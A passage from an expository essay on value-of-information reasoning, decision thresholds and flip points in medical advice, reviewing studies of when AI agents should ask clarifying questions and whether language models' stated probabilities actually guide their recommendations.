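| 0.08 to 0.54 | Test, and treat if positive | B (0.12) and C (0.195) |
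| Above 0.54 | Treat without testing | A (0.55) |

The middle zone depends on the cost of the test. If the test cost 0.1, the zone would run from 0.05 to 0.62 and include A. If it cost more than 0.64, the zone would disappear and the single threshold of 0.20 would apply again.

*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* describes how having a test changes a doctor's decision. Where malaria is common and no test is available, a fever is enough reason to treat a child, because the disease can kill and the drugs are affordable. When a rapid test is available, the doctor must first decide whether to use it, and should use it only if the result could change the treatment.

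*Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* applies this rule to Xpert, a test for tuberculosis. For one patient with HIV in Uganda, a negative result would bring the probability of tuberculosis below the treatment threshold, so the doctor would withhold treatment. Another patient's probability would stay above the threshold even after a negative result, so that patient should start treatment without the test.

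### The value of more data for a prediction model

Researchers can also calculate whether a model needs further study. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, used a model that predicts the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack. They built it from the records of 17,796 patients outside the United States and checked it on 500 American patients, 43 of whom died. American doctors could treat everyone, treat no one, or treat only patients whose predicted risk is above a decision threshold. With only 500 patients, it is uncertain which strategy is best.

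The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw plausible values for the death rate and for the model's sensitivity and specificity, given the 500 patients.
2. Find the best strategy for those values.
3. Simulate a new study of a chosen size and find the strategy that doctors would pick after seeing its results.
4. Repeat this a million times and average the results.

At a threshold of 2%, perfect knowledge of the model's performance would be worth 0.00125 per patient, where correctly identifying one patient who would die counts as 1. The United States has about 800,000 heart attacks a year, so the total gain would be equivalent to correctly identifying about 1,000 more such patients a year. A study of 1,000 patients would provide about 80% of that gain, and enrolling more than 4,000 would add little.

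At thresholds of 5% and 10%, the value of more data was zero. The model's performance was still uncertain, but using it was so clearly the best strategy that more data would not change the choice. Whether a further study is worthwhile therefore depends on how harmful each of the two errors is, which determines the threshold, as well as on the amount of data.

"Perfect information" is narrower here than it was for patient B. It means knowing how well the model works across the population, but not which patients will die. Like the bootstrap, the calculation accounts only for sampling error, so a new study could be worth much more than calculated if the 500 patients were unlike those in other American hospitals. Sadatsafavi and colleagues do not say how large a study should be, because they measure value in correctly identified patients and would need a fuller analysis to compare that with a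 research budget.

In *Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development*, Safari, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2024) extend the method to data for building a model. Developers can use it to decide whether to collect more records or start testing the model they have.

Some decision makers may want more data even when the expected gain is small. Cruz and Korthauer (2023), in *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA*, point out that hospitals may never recover the costs of replacing standard care with something worse. A risk-neutral decision maker would still adopt the strategy that looks best today, as Vickers and colleagues advise, while a more cautious one might keep the old strategy until the evidence is stronger. Cruz and Korthauer do not take sides. Including the cost of switching and switching back in the calculation removes part of the disagreement,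 because it gives even a risk-neutral hospital a reason to wait.

### When people ask

People follow a roughly similar logic in conversation. In *Act or Clarify?* (2026), Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues gave 120 people short scenarios and asked how likely they would be to respond in various ways. In one, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. When an instruction was ambiguous, people rated themselves about 20 points more likely, on a 100-point scale, to ask what the speaker meant. A third possible meaning made no further difference. High stakes, such as the risk of breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, also made people more likely to ask, though by much less.

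Tsvilodub and colleagues explain such choices with expected regret, which is how much someone can expect to lose by acting now instead of with full information. Expected regret equals the EVPI.

### A language model that calculates whether to ask

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this calculation into AI agents. Users often leave out details that an agent needs. Someone who asks for a flight to London may not mention a budget or a preferred departure time. The agent can ask, but too many questions make it annoying to use. Dong and colleagues' agent decides as follows:

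1. The language model gives a probability for each thing the user might want or, in a medical case, each disease the patient might have.
2. The agent calculates the expected utility of the best action available now. Utility is a score for how good an outcome is, so higher is better.
3. The model proposes a few yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions and predicts how likely each answer is.
4. For each possible answer, the model revises its probabilities and the agent recalculates the expected utility of the best action.
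5. The agent averages these utilities over the possible answers, then subtracts the utility from step 2 and the cost of asking.
6. If the best question has a positive net value, the agent asks it and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

Dong and colleagues tested the agent on four tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from 2025. In the first, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals by asking yes-or-no questions. In the second, it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases, and a correct answer earned 10 points instead of 1. In the third, it had to predict which of three flights a user would prefer, given the user's five earlier choices. In the fourth, it had to buy a product in a simulated online shop after the researchers had removed details from the request.

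The main comparison was with agents that kept asking questions until their stated confidence reached a cut-off. Dong and colleagues tried several cut-offs and used the best one for each task and question cost. They also tested agents that asked a fixed number of questions, asked none, or decided for themselves when to stop.

They report that the value-of-information agent matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With GPT-4.1 and a question cost of 0.01, it identified 76% of the animals and 78% of the diseases. With the most accurate confidence cut-off, 0.9, the figures were 59% and 65%. The count of 18 seems to treat some narrow losses as matches. In the same condition, an agent that always asked the maximum number of questions scored 14.40 on the two tasks combined, compared with 14.14 for the value-of-information agent.

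Two conversations show why a confidence cut-off works badly when the stakes vary. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05 in both. In the medical case, the model's confidence in irritable bowel syndrome was 90% after nine questions, so an agent with a cut-off of 0.9 would have stopped there with the wrong diagnosis. The value-of-information agent calculated that another question was still worth asking, and it reached the correct diagnosis, constipation, after 13. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed "alpaca", with a confidence of only 55%. An agent with the cut-off would have continued until question 17, although the prize was only one point.

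### Reliance on the model's own probabilities

The agent did worse when questions were expensive. These are Gemini's combined scores for the animal and medical tasks:

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Score of best alternative | Score of value-of-information agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence cut-off of 0.9 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Confidence cut-off of 0.9 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask 5 questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
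| 0.10 | Confidence cut-off of 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

At the highest cost, the agent would have done better by asking no questions. That should not happen on average if its probabilities are accurate, because it asks only when it expects the answer to be worth more than the question costs. Unless the result is due to chance, the model must have overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably well calibrated for animals but less so for diseases, the task with the higher stakes.

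Overconfidence can cause the opposite error. The question about patient B's parents is worth 0.50 multiplied by the chance that B is at higher risk. If a model estimates this chance at 2% instead of 28%, the calculated value falls from 0.14 to 0.01, which is probably too low to justify asking. The calculation is least reliable when a question would help most, because an overconfident model underestimates the chance that the answer will differ from its prediction.

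Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because nobody has to tune a cut-off, but someone still has to set the utilities and the penalty for asking a question. The agent was more careful with diseases than with animals because the researchers had made a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much. A hospital or company using the method would have to choose these numbers itself, and a bad choice would make the agent ask too many questions or too few.

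### What a question costs

To compare the value of an answer with the burden of getting it, we must measure both in the same unit. Asking about B's parents is worthwhile if the burden is less than 14% of the harm of a needless treatment. For C, the limit is 2.5%. A brief question to the patient could fall below both limits, while a three-week genetic test might exceed both. Waiting adds to the burden if the disease can get worse in the meantime.

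Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, which they describe as a first approximation. A tenth question probably annoys people more than the first. They also note that answering questions may require people to reveal private information, such as medical symptoms.

Sometimes an agent can act first and let the user correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compares the value of asking with the value of acting and possibly being corrected. It counts the user's effort in reading questions, writing answers and correcting mistakes. When corrections took little effort, the agent often calculated that asking first had no advantage. Acting first therefore suits tasks where a mistake is easy to correct, such as wording an answer or suggesting a restaurant, but not surgery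 or an irreversible payment.

In simulated household tasks, the agent satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for an agent trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Language models that reasoned without this calculation generally asked fewer questions when they were set to reason more, so more reasoning is not a dependable way to get a model to ask. Other language models played the users in these experiments, so the results do not show how real people would react to the questions.

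An agent may also need to ask a question for reasons other than uncertainty. The calculation in *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) includes whether the agent is authorized to act. An agent can be certain that a customer wants to cancel a contract and still need permission to cancel it. The customer's "yes" then has value even though the agent learns nothing new about what the customer wants.

### Changes in belief and changes in action

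Forecasters use "value of information" differently, to mean how much learning about one event would tell them about another outcome. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, looked for events in the coming decades that would tell people most about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 24 people, of whom 21 were experts on AI or related risks and three were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In interviews of about an hour, each person named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate of the risk.

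The team turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the team used their forecasts to choose a smaller set for closer study. For each of these, the superforecasters estimated the probability that the event would happen and the risk of extinction if it did. One question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would be preventing large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money.

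McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from the interviews with 10 popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

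The ninefold gain is weak evidence that the interviews themselves produce better questions. Most of the 13 questions had already done well in a screening round, while the platform questions were chosen for their popularity. Single forecasters also strongly influenced the averages. One gave the scenario about voting and money a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That forecaster's answers were the main reason the scenario ranked first among the questions for 2030.

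The study's measure counts changes in belief. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

Value of a question = P(yes) × divergence between the forecast after a "yes" and the forecast now + P(no) × divergence between the forecast after a "no" and the forecast now

McCaslin and colleagues report the result as a percentage of its maximum. This percentage is the share of the uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average. The formula does not include actions, costs or a decision threshold.

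This measure would rank A first of the three patients, because learning A's family history would remove 19% of the uncertainty about whether A is ill, compared with 14% for B and 0.1% for C. But the answer would not change A's treatment. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make the same objection to agents that choose questions by how much uncertainty the answers would remove, since such agents may ask about things irrelevant to the task.

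A high score is still a reasonable first filter, because an answer that doesn't change people's beliefs will rarely change what they do. To tell whether a forecasting question matters for a decision, someone also has to name the options and the level of risk at which they would switch from one to another. A government that would restrict AI development only if the risk of extinction were above 10% gains little from an answer that could move its estimate from 0.1% to 1%.

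The forecasts also include guesses about how people would respond. A reader of the Institute's summary asked why experts thought a "warning shot" (an early incident caused by AI) would make extinction more likely, when it might prompt governments to act. The Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that in another of its projects a similar group expected escalating warning shots to lower the risk.

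### Questions that matter only together

Dong and colleagues' agent looks only one step ahead, so it values each question as if it had to act right after the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also limit how far their agent looks ahead, because planning for every possible conversation would take too much computation. An agent with limited lookahead can miss useful questions.

Suppose, for example, that Patient A's doctor can ask about A's parents for free and can also use the test described above, which costs 0.2. The question alone is worth nothing. The test alone is not worth its cost, because the expected cost is 0.465 with testing and 0.45 with immediate treatment. An agent that looked only one step ahead would therefore treat A immediately.

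But the doctor can do better by first asking whether either parent had the disease, because the answer shows whether the test is worth doing. If a parent had it, A's risk is 0.80, and treating without testing has an expected loss of 0.20. If neither did, the risk is 0.30, and testing has an expected loss of 0.39. The average expected loss is 0.295, a reduction of 0.155.

Two sources of information can also overlap. For B, asking about the parents is worth 0.14 if no test is available, but only 0.083 if the doctor can also order one, because the test would catch many of the same errors.

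In other cases, two answers change the recommendation only in combination, as in the two-way threshold analysis for patient B. If one question could reveal a risk of at most 0.15 and the other a cost of untreated disease of at most 6, neither question would have value alone, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would ask neither.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to measure such combinations directly. They asked the superforecasters for the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations of answers to four of their most informative questions, and for the risk of extinction given each combination. On average, the seven who replied thought the risk would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did. The number of combinations doubles with each added question, so this approach is practical only for a short list.

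A safeguard that takes less computation is to calculate the value of having all the obtainable answers at once. No sequence of questions can be worth more than that, so an agent can safely stop if this value is below the lowest cost of any single question. For patient A, knowing both the family history and the test result would be worth 0.255, which is more than either one costs, so the agent should look for a good sequence of questions before it recommends treatment.

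## Checking that a language model's stated probabilities guide its advice

Suppose a language model gives patient B's risk of disease as 0.12 and advises against treatment, and the threshold for treating is 0.20. A reader would expect the advice to change if new evidence raised the risk above 0.20. But the model might give 0.25 if someone asked again or reworded the question. It might also not have based its advice on the 0.12, in which case the advice could change at some other risk, or never.

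### How to run the check

Anyone who can send a model questions can test for both problems:

1. Give the model the evidence and ask only for the probability, without mentioning costs or options.
2. Repeat this in new conversations to see how much the number varies.
3. Ask for the probability again with the costs included. It should stay the same, because the cost of an error is not evidence about whether the patient is ill.
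4. In separate conversations, give the same evidence and costs and ask for a recommendation. Vary the cost ratio widely.
5. Compare the cost ratio at which the recommendation switches with the ratio that the stated probability implies.

A model that states a probability p should switch its advice at a cost ratio of (1 − p)/p. For patient B, the stated probability is 0.12 and the switch should come at 7.3, so the model should advise against treatment at a ratio of 4 and in favour of it at 10. If it switches only at 20, it is acting as if the risk were about 0.05, and if it switches at 2, as if the risk were 0.33.

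A late switch could mean that the model is using a lower probability than it states, or that it is giving untreated disease less weight than the prompt specifies. Repeating the check on many patients at the same cost ratio helps distinguish these explanations. If the model recommends treatment for nearly everyone with a stated risk above 0.35 and hardly anyone below it, the advice follows the stated probability but uses the wrong threshold. If stated risks are similar for the patients it would treat and those it wouldn't, the stated probability isn't guiding the advice.

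*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of prompts for this check. One case is a 58-year-old former smoker who has passed red urine once, without pain, and now feels fine. The first prompt asks for the probability that he needs emergency care now, and the second asks whether he should go to the emergency department. The third adds that a missed emergency is 10 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. The fourth gives the resulting probability threshold, 0.09. A model that follows the fourth prompt but not the third can apply a threshold but can't work one out from the relative harms.

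### Evidence that models ignore the costs

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models questions from three benchmarks. A correct answer earned 1 point, declining to answer earned 0, and a wrong answer lost the number of points stated in the prompt. If the penalty is λ, answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 0.50 for a penalty of 1, 0.91 for 10 and 0.99 for 100.

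The models' stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, which is correct, but they also went on answering almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, their choices matched the rule in only 12% to 62% of cases when the penalty was 10 or more. Overconfidence inflates even these figures, because a model that always answers will match the rule whenever its stated confidence is above the threshold. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

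All ten models scored better when Wang and colleagues applied the rule for them in code. GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But every model still scored below zero, the score it would have received for never answering. The rule depends on the model's stated confidence, which was usually much too high.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, also report that models' actions can conflict with their stated beliefs. They tested whether models bet in the direction their beliefs imply. The test is lenient because a model can bet in the right direction and still switch at the wrong odds.

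### Evidence that choices follow the stated probability

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They offered GPT, Claude and Llama models a series of nine contracts, each to solve one programming task. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined.

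Every model overestimated its chances of success. Given those estimates, however, the models' decisions were roughly those that would maximise expected utility. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of them and made money, although its estimates fell only a little. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as strong risk aversion. Alternatively, its failures may have affected its choices directly rather than through its stated estimates.

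The emergency study gives more detailed evidence because it varied how much each kind of error counted. Yamin and colleagues tested six GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models, each at three levels of reasoning, on 1,248 cases. A missed emergency counted for between a hundredth and a hundred times as much as an unnecessary referral. For each model and weighting, they found the single threshold on the stated probability that best reproduced the model's choices. That threshold generally reproduced 80% to 100% of the choices.

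That threshold did not always match the one the prompt called for. The GPT and DeepSeek models followed the requested ratios closely across most of the range when they reasoned first. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted to the ratios. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research with a similar finding, that models tend to fall back on their own preferences instead of adopting the user's.

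A model that only partly adjusts to the stated harms can give wrong advice. Suppose a model is told that untreated disease is 10 times as bad as needless treatment. It should then recommend treatment when the probability of disease is above 0.09. If it acts as if the ratio were 5, its threshold will be 0.17, and it will advise against treating patient B, whose probability is 0.12, although the stated ratio favours treatment. If its report gave 0.09 as the flip point, that would also mislead readers, because its advice actually changes at 0.17.

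When the prompt gave no costs, the implied ratio varied with the model and the amount of reasoning. A developer who leaves the costs out therefore accepts a value judgement that nobody chose. Calculating a flip point for such advice requires working out the implied ratio first.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether it matters how a prompt describes how bad each kind of error is. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They presented each decision in three equivalent ways. For a threshold of 33%, for example, the prompt could state the threshold, say that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer a bet at 2:1 odds.

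GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds the researchers plotted, came closest to the requested thresholds, and changing the description made little difference. Weaker models switched at different points depending on the description, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet. The researchers also tried to predict each model's answers from its other 15 answers about the same case. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved more than 90% of the predictive performance of all 15 answers.

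### Information missing from the stated probability

A model's choice can also reflect evidence that its stated probability leaves out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for this in four medical tasks with 200 cases each. They asked GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout for a probability, and separately for a diagnosis or a decision to defer. If the probability reflects all the evidence the model has picked up about the illness, then adding the model's choice should not improve a prediction of who is ill based on that probability.

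The model's choice contained information beyond its stated probability in all 16 combinations of model and task, though usually not much. Adding the choice reduced the error in predicting the illness by an average of 15% for Llama and 5–6% for the others. If a model states a low risk but still recommends treatment, the recommendation may reflect a symptom that the stated risk doesn't account for. A person should review such a case before assuming the stated risk is right.

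This test didn't specify how bad each kind of error would be, so it can't show whether the models switched at the right point. The models generally became more likely to diagnose the disease as their stated probability rose. The only clear exception was Llama on the task about children with fever.

Research on a simpler task suggests that reasoning brings a model's actions closer to its beliefs. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,194 moves by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, in a maze with a key and a locked door. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activations instead of asking for them, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They measured the gap as the value the model lost by not making the best move given its estimated beliefs. The gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately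 and 0.268 when it reasoned first.

These figures are rough because the inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. Some of the gap may therefore come from errors in measuring what the model valued. The clearest evidence of a mismatch is three moves in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

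### Why the studies disagree

The studies with stated probabilities differ in what they asked and in how they decided where a choice should switch:

| Study | Probability of | Choice | Costs of error | Expected switching point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Own answer being right | Answer or abstain | Varied widely | Calculated from the stated costs |
| Barkan and colleagues | Own success at a task | Accept or decline | Always $1 | Fitted to the model's choices |
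| Yamin and colleagues (diagnosis) | Patient being ill | Diagnose or defer | Not stated | None; any costs allowed |
| Yamin and colleagues (emergencies) | Patient needing emergency care | Refer or not | Varied widely | Fitted, then compared with the stated costs |
| Smolin and Wilder | Event in the case | Act or not | Varied | Fitted, then compared with the stated costs |

A fitted threshold is easier to match, because a model that consistently applies its own threshold will pass even if it ignores the costs in the prompt. A model that refers every patient will also pass, because a threshold below its lowest stated probability fits all its choices. Agreement with a fitted threshold is therefore convincing only if the threshold also moves when the costs change.

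The range of penalties tested may explain most of the conflict between the results of Wang and colleagues and those of Barkan and colleagues. When a contract can gain or lose $1, a risk-neutral model should accept it if it puts its chance of success above 0.5. An overconfident model's estimates will usually be above that, so it should accept most contracts, but a model that ignored its estimates and accepted everything would look just as rational. In the quiz experiment, too, choices matched the rule well when the penalty was 5 or less. Always answering looks sensible when penalties are small and reckless when they are large, so a check with a single ratio of loss to gain can't detect a model that answers regardless of its estimates.

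The type of choice also matters. GPT-5-mini ignored the penalties in the quiz but followed the costs in the emergency cases when it reasoned first. Reasoning can't fully explain the difference, because the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 matched the rule less often than any other model in the quiz. Wang and colleagues suspect that training and leaderboards have taught models always to answer. That habit would do less damage in the emergency cases, where referring a patient and not referring one are both answers.

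Models do sometimes abstain. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later chose whether to show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Four models without reasoning abstained on 6% to 83% of questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. In most cases, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Stated confidence scored between 0.51 and 0.68 at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

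Kumaran's result limits what the check can show. A model's probability and its advice can agree because both come from the same mistake. Passing the check shows that a flip point calculated from the stated probability describes the system's behaviour, but the probability still has to be compared with real outcomes to see whether it is accurate.

A developer should run the check on the actual system, with the options and consequences it will face. If the advice doesn't follow the stated probability, code can apply the decision threshold instead, or further training may make the advice consistent with the probability. Using code ensures that the recommendation changes at the correct probability, but discards any extra information in the model's own choice.

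### Measuring random variation first

A recommendation that changes after someone rewords the question may have changed by chance. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and even with the randomness turned down, the same request can get different answers. Any test of wording therefore needs a baseline for how often the recommendation changes when the identical request is repeated.

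Suppose we ask a model the same question about patient B ten times, and nine of the answers are "do not treat." Of the 45 possible pairs of answers, 9 disagree, so the baseline is 20%. When we reword the question, only two of ten answers are "do not treat," and 16 of the 45 pairs disagree, for a baseline of 36%. If we then compare each answer to the original question with each answer to the reworded one, 74 of the 100 pairs disagree. That is far more than either baseline, so the wording has changed the advice. Random variation could have explained a figure of about 30%.

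The stated probability also needs to be checked by repeating the request. If ten answers put B's risk between 0.10 and 0.14, the variation doesn't matter for a threshold of 0.20. If they range from 0.08 to 0.25, the system could give opposite advice to two identical patients, and a single answer is not enough to calculate a flip point.

The model has to reason afresh each time it is asked for a probability. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case several times, and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Reusing one piece of reasoning and asking again only for the final number would miss that half.

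### Gains and losses

"A 60% chance of success" and "a 40% chance of not succeeding" contain the same information. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give the same advice for both. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, each with four probabilities of a good outcome. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to a proposed action.

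The answer differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.41% of cases. The rate was 63% for GPT-4o-mini and between 22% and 33% for the other six models. Only 0.63% of cases switched between "yes" and "no". Nearly all the changes involved "uncertain", most often from "uncertain" in the gain version to "no" in the loss version.

Counting only complete reversals would therefore make these models look much more stable than they are. A person who hears "no" may stop there, without ordering the test or getting the second opinion that "uncertain" might have prompted. If a model's choice between these answers depends on whether the user mentioned success or failure, "uncertain" is not a reliable sign that the recommendation could easily change.

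The researchers then tested three of the models on 32 scenarios in more conversational language, asking each question three times:

| Comparison | Answers that differed |
|---|---|
| Same wording, repeated | 7.12% |
| Gain against loss wording | 34.20% |
| Gain against loss, with an instruction to focus on the underlying probabilities | 22.83% |
| Gain against loss, with both probabilities stated | 6.68% |

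Stating both probabilities worked much better than telling the model to look past the wording. It reduced the difference to about the level of random variation. But Zhang and colleagues measured that variation with the conversational prompts. It may be lower when the prompt gives both probabilities, so a small framing effect could remain.

A system can easily apply the remedy by rewriting "a 60% chance of success" as "a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure" before it asks for a recommendation. This makes the advice more consistent but not necessarily better. Most of the scenarios didn't specify all the possible losses, so nobody can say which answers were right.

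### The order of the options

A model's answers can be perfectly repeatable and still depend on something irrelevant. Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) tested four systems that return a probability for each option, along with three ordinary language models, in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*. One task was to classify people or objects from a row of data, for example by predicting from past donations whether someone would give blood again.

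GPT-6 Luna Decisions, the system behind OpenAI's Decisions API, always gave the same decision when the researchers repeated a request exactly. But reversing the order of the options changed 23% of its classifications. On this and two other tasks, at least 92% of the changes were to the option that now came first. Even among classifications with a probability of at least 0.8, 14% changed.

The other three decision systems were much more stable, with 2% to 8% of classifications changing when the researchers renamed or reordered the options. One of them, Clef, is stable partly because its code sorts the options before the model reads them. A developer can do the same, but sorting only hides a model's preference for the first option by keeping the order fixed. To check whether that preference is large enough to change the advice, a developer can send the options in both orders and compare the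 results.

Every model changed about a third or more of its classifications under at least one new layout of the data, such as reordering the columns or writing each row as sentences. Some models' overall accuracy hardly changed, because they gained about as many right answers as they lost.

The changes were concentrated where the decision systems gave low probabilities. Among the quarter of Jev's classifications with the highest probability, only 0.9% changed under at least one new layout of the data, compared with 33.8% of all its classifications. In this task the system picked the most likely class, so a low probability also meant that the case was close to the point where the choice would change. When some errors are more serious than others, as for patient B, even a high-probability answer can be close to that point.

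### Why agreement between repeated answers is not enough

A model can give the same wrong answer every time it is asked, so developers who treat agreement across repeated runs as a sign of reliability can be misled. *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 by giving each a table of statistical results for genes and asking it to pick the top 20 from a group of borderline cases. Each model returned an identical list in all ten of its runs. Gemini's list matched the correct one, GPT-5.2's had an overlap score of 0.14 (where 1 means identical lists), and Claude's contained no correct genes.

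Riasat also compared two prompts for ranking the genes and found that Gemini's two lists had an overlap of only 0.08. This is weaker evidence of sensitivity to wording, because one prompt emphasised statistical significance and the other effect size, which could justify different lists.

Agreement between repeated answers is even weaker evidence that a recommendation is robust, because every repeat uses the same evidence. A model that correctly puts patient B's risk at 0.12 could advise against treatment 100 times out of 100, even though there is a 28% chance that B's risk is 0.30, which would make treatment the better option. The share of repeated answers that disagree therefore doesn't measure the flip probability, nor does the spread of the stated probabilities measure the plausible range of the risk.

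Disagreement can be misleading too. Patient C's mean risk of 0.195 is so close to the threshold that small random changes could make a model alternate between "treat" and "do not treat". The two options are almost equally good for C, so these flips would make little difference to C's expected outcome.

To find out whether the recommendation is fragile, the developer has to change the evidence. For patient B, the developer can make two copies of the record, adding to one that a parent had the disease and to the other that neither parent did. The stated risk should move to about 0.30 for the first copy and 0.05 for the second, and only the first should change the advice to treatment. If rewording the original record changes the advice as often as adding the family history does, the test can't distinguish a fragile recommendation from an unstable model, and the developer should fix the prompt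 or the model before reporting a flip point.

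## Writing the warning so that readers can use it

Once a developer has confirmed that a system's advice responds to the evidence, the system can warn readers when that advice is fragile. The reader may be a doctor with a minute to spare, so the warning has to make the next step clear. A usable report contains:

1. the recommendation
2. the input it depends on most
3. that input's current value and plausible range
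4. the flip point
5. the option that takes over beyond the flip point
6. the cheapest way to find out which side of the flip point the input is on
7. what to do if nobody can find out.

The last item, the fallback, matters because some readers can't get the answer and still have to choose. It is usually the original recommendation, which already allows for the uncertainty.

### Reports for patients A and B

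Suppose that no test for the disease is available and that the system doesn't know whether either patient's parents had it. It could present its advice in three ways:

| Format | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | Treat. Diagnosis: ill (55% confidence). | Do not treat. Diagnosis: well (88% confidence). |
| Generic disclaimer | Treat. This advice may be wrong. Please use your own judgment. | Do not treat. This advice may be wrong. Please use your own judgment. |
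| Full report | Treat. A's risk of disease is about 55%, and treatment is the better option above 20%. A's family history is missing, but the risk is at least 30% either way, so there is no need to ask. | Do not treat, unless one of B's parents had the disease. B's risk is 30% if a parent had it and 5% if not, or about 12% on average. Treatment is the better option above 20%. Please ask B. About 28% of patients like B answer yes. If B does not know, do not treat. |

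The disclaimer is the same for both patients, and only the full report shows that B needs a question and A doesn't.

A's report mentions the missing family history even though it wouldn't change the advice. If the system left this out, the doctor couldn't tell whether it had considered the family history or overlooked it. The reassurance covers only the family history, because a test result could still change the advice.

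### What to include and what to leave out

According to research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), speakers generally prefer to express uncertainty in words, while listeners prefer numbers. In medicine and intelligence analysis, where a misunderstanding can do serious harm, speakers tend to prefer numbers too. A fragility warning needs numbers because the reader has to compare the current value with the flip point. "Unlikely" could describe a risk of 12% or 25%, and those two risks would lead to opposite advice for B.

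Some readers struggle with percentages, and a figure from a machine can seem more precise than it is. The system should therefore report Patient B's risk as "about 12%", not 12.3%. But rounding can hide which side of the decision threshold a value is on. Patient C's mean risk is 19.5%, and rounding it to 20% would put it exactly on the threshold. For C, the system should report that the two options are about equally good.

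A warning often needs to name only the one input that would settle the advice. For B, that input is the family history. The advice also depends on how bad untreated disease is compared with needless treatment, but doctors put it at 3 to 6 times as bad, and the family history settles the advice anywhere in that range. If B's risk is 5%, treatment is better only when untreated disease is at least 19 times as bad. If the risk is 30%, treatment is better whenever the figure is above 2.3. B's report can therefore leave the exact figure out. When no single answer would settle the advice, the system should list the questions in the order it would ask them.

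Sometimes the recommendation depends on the reader's values even when the facts are known. Suppose doctors know that a patient's risk is 18%. Treatment is then better if untreated disease is more than about 4.6 times as bad as needless treatment, and learning more about the patient's risk won't show whether it is. The system could tell the patient, "Treatment is the better choice if you would accept five needless treatments to prevent one untreated illness, but not if you would accept at most four." If the patient has no view, the system could use the clinic's usual figure of 4 and recommend against treatment.

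### Experiments with forecasts and advice

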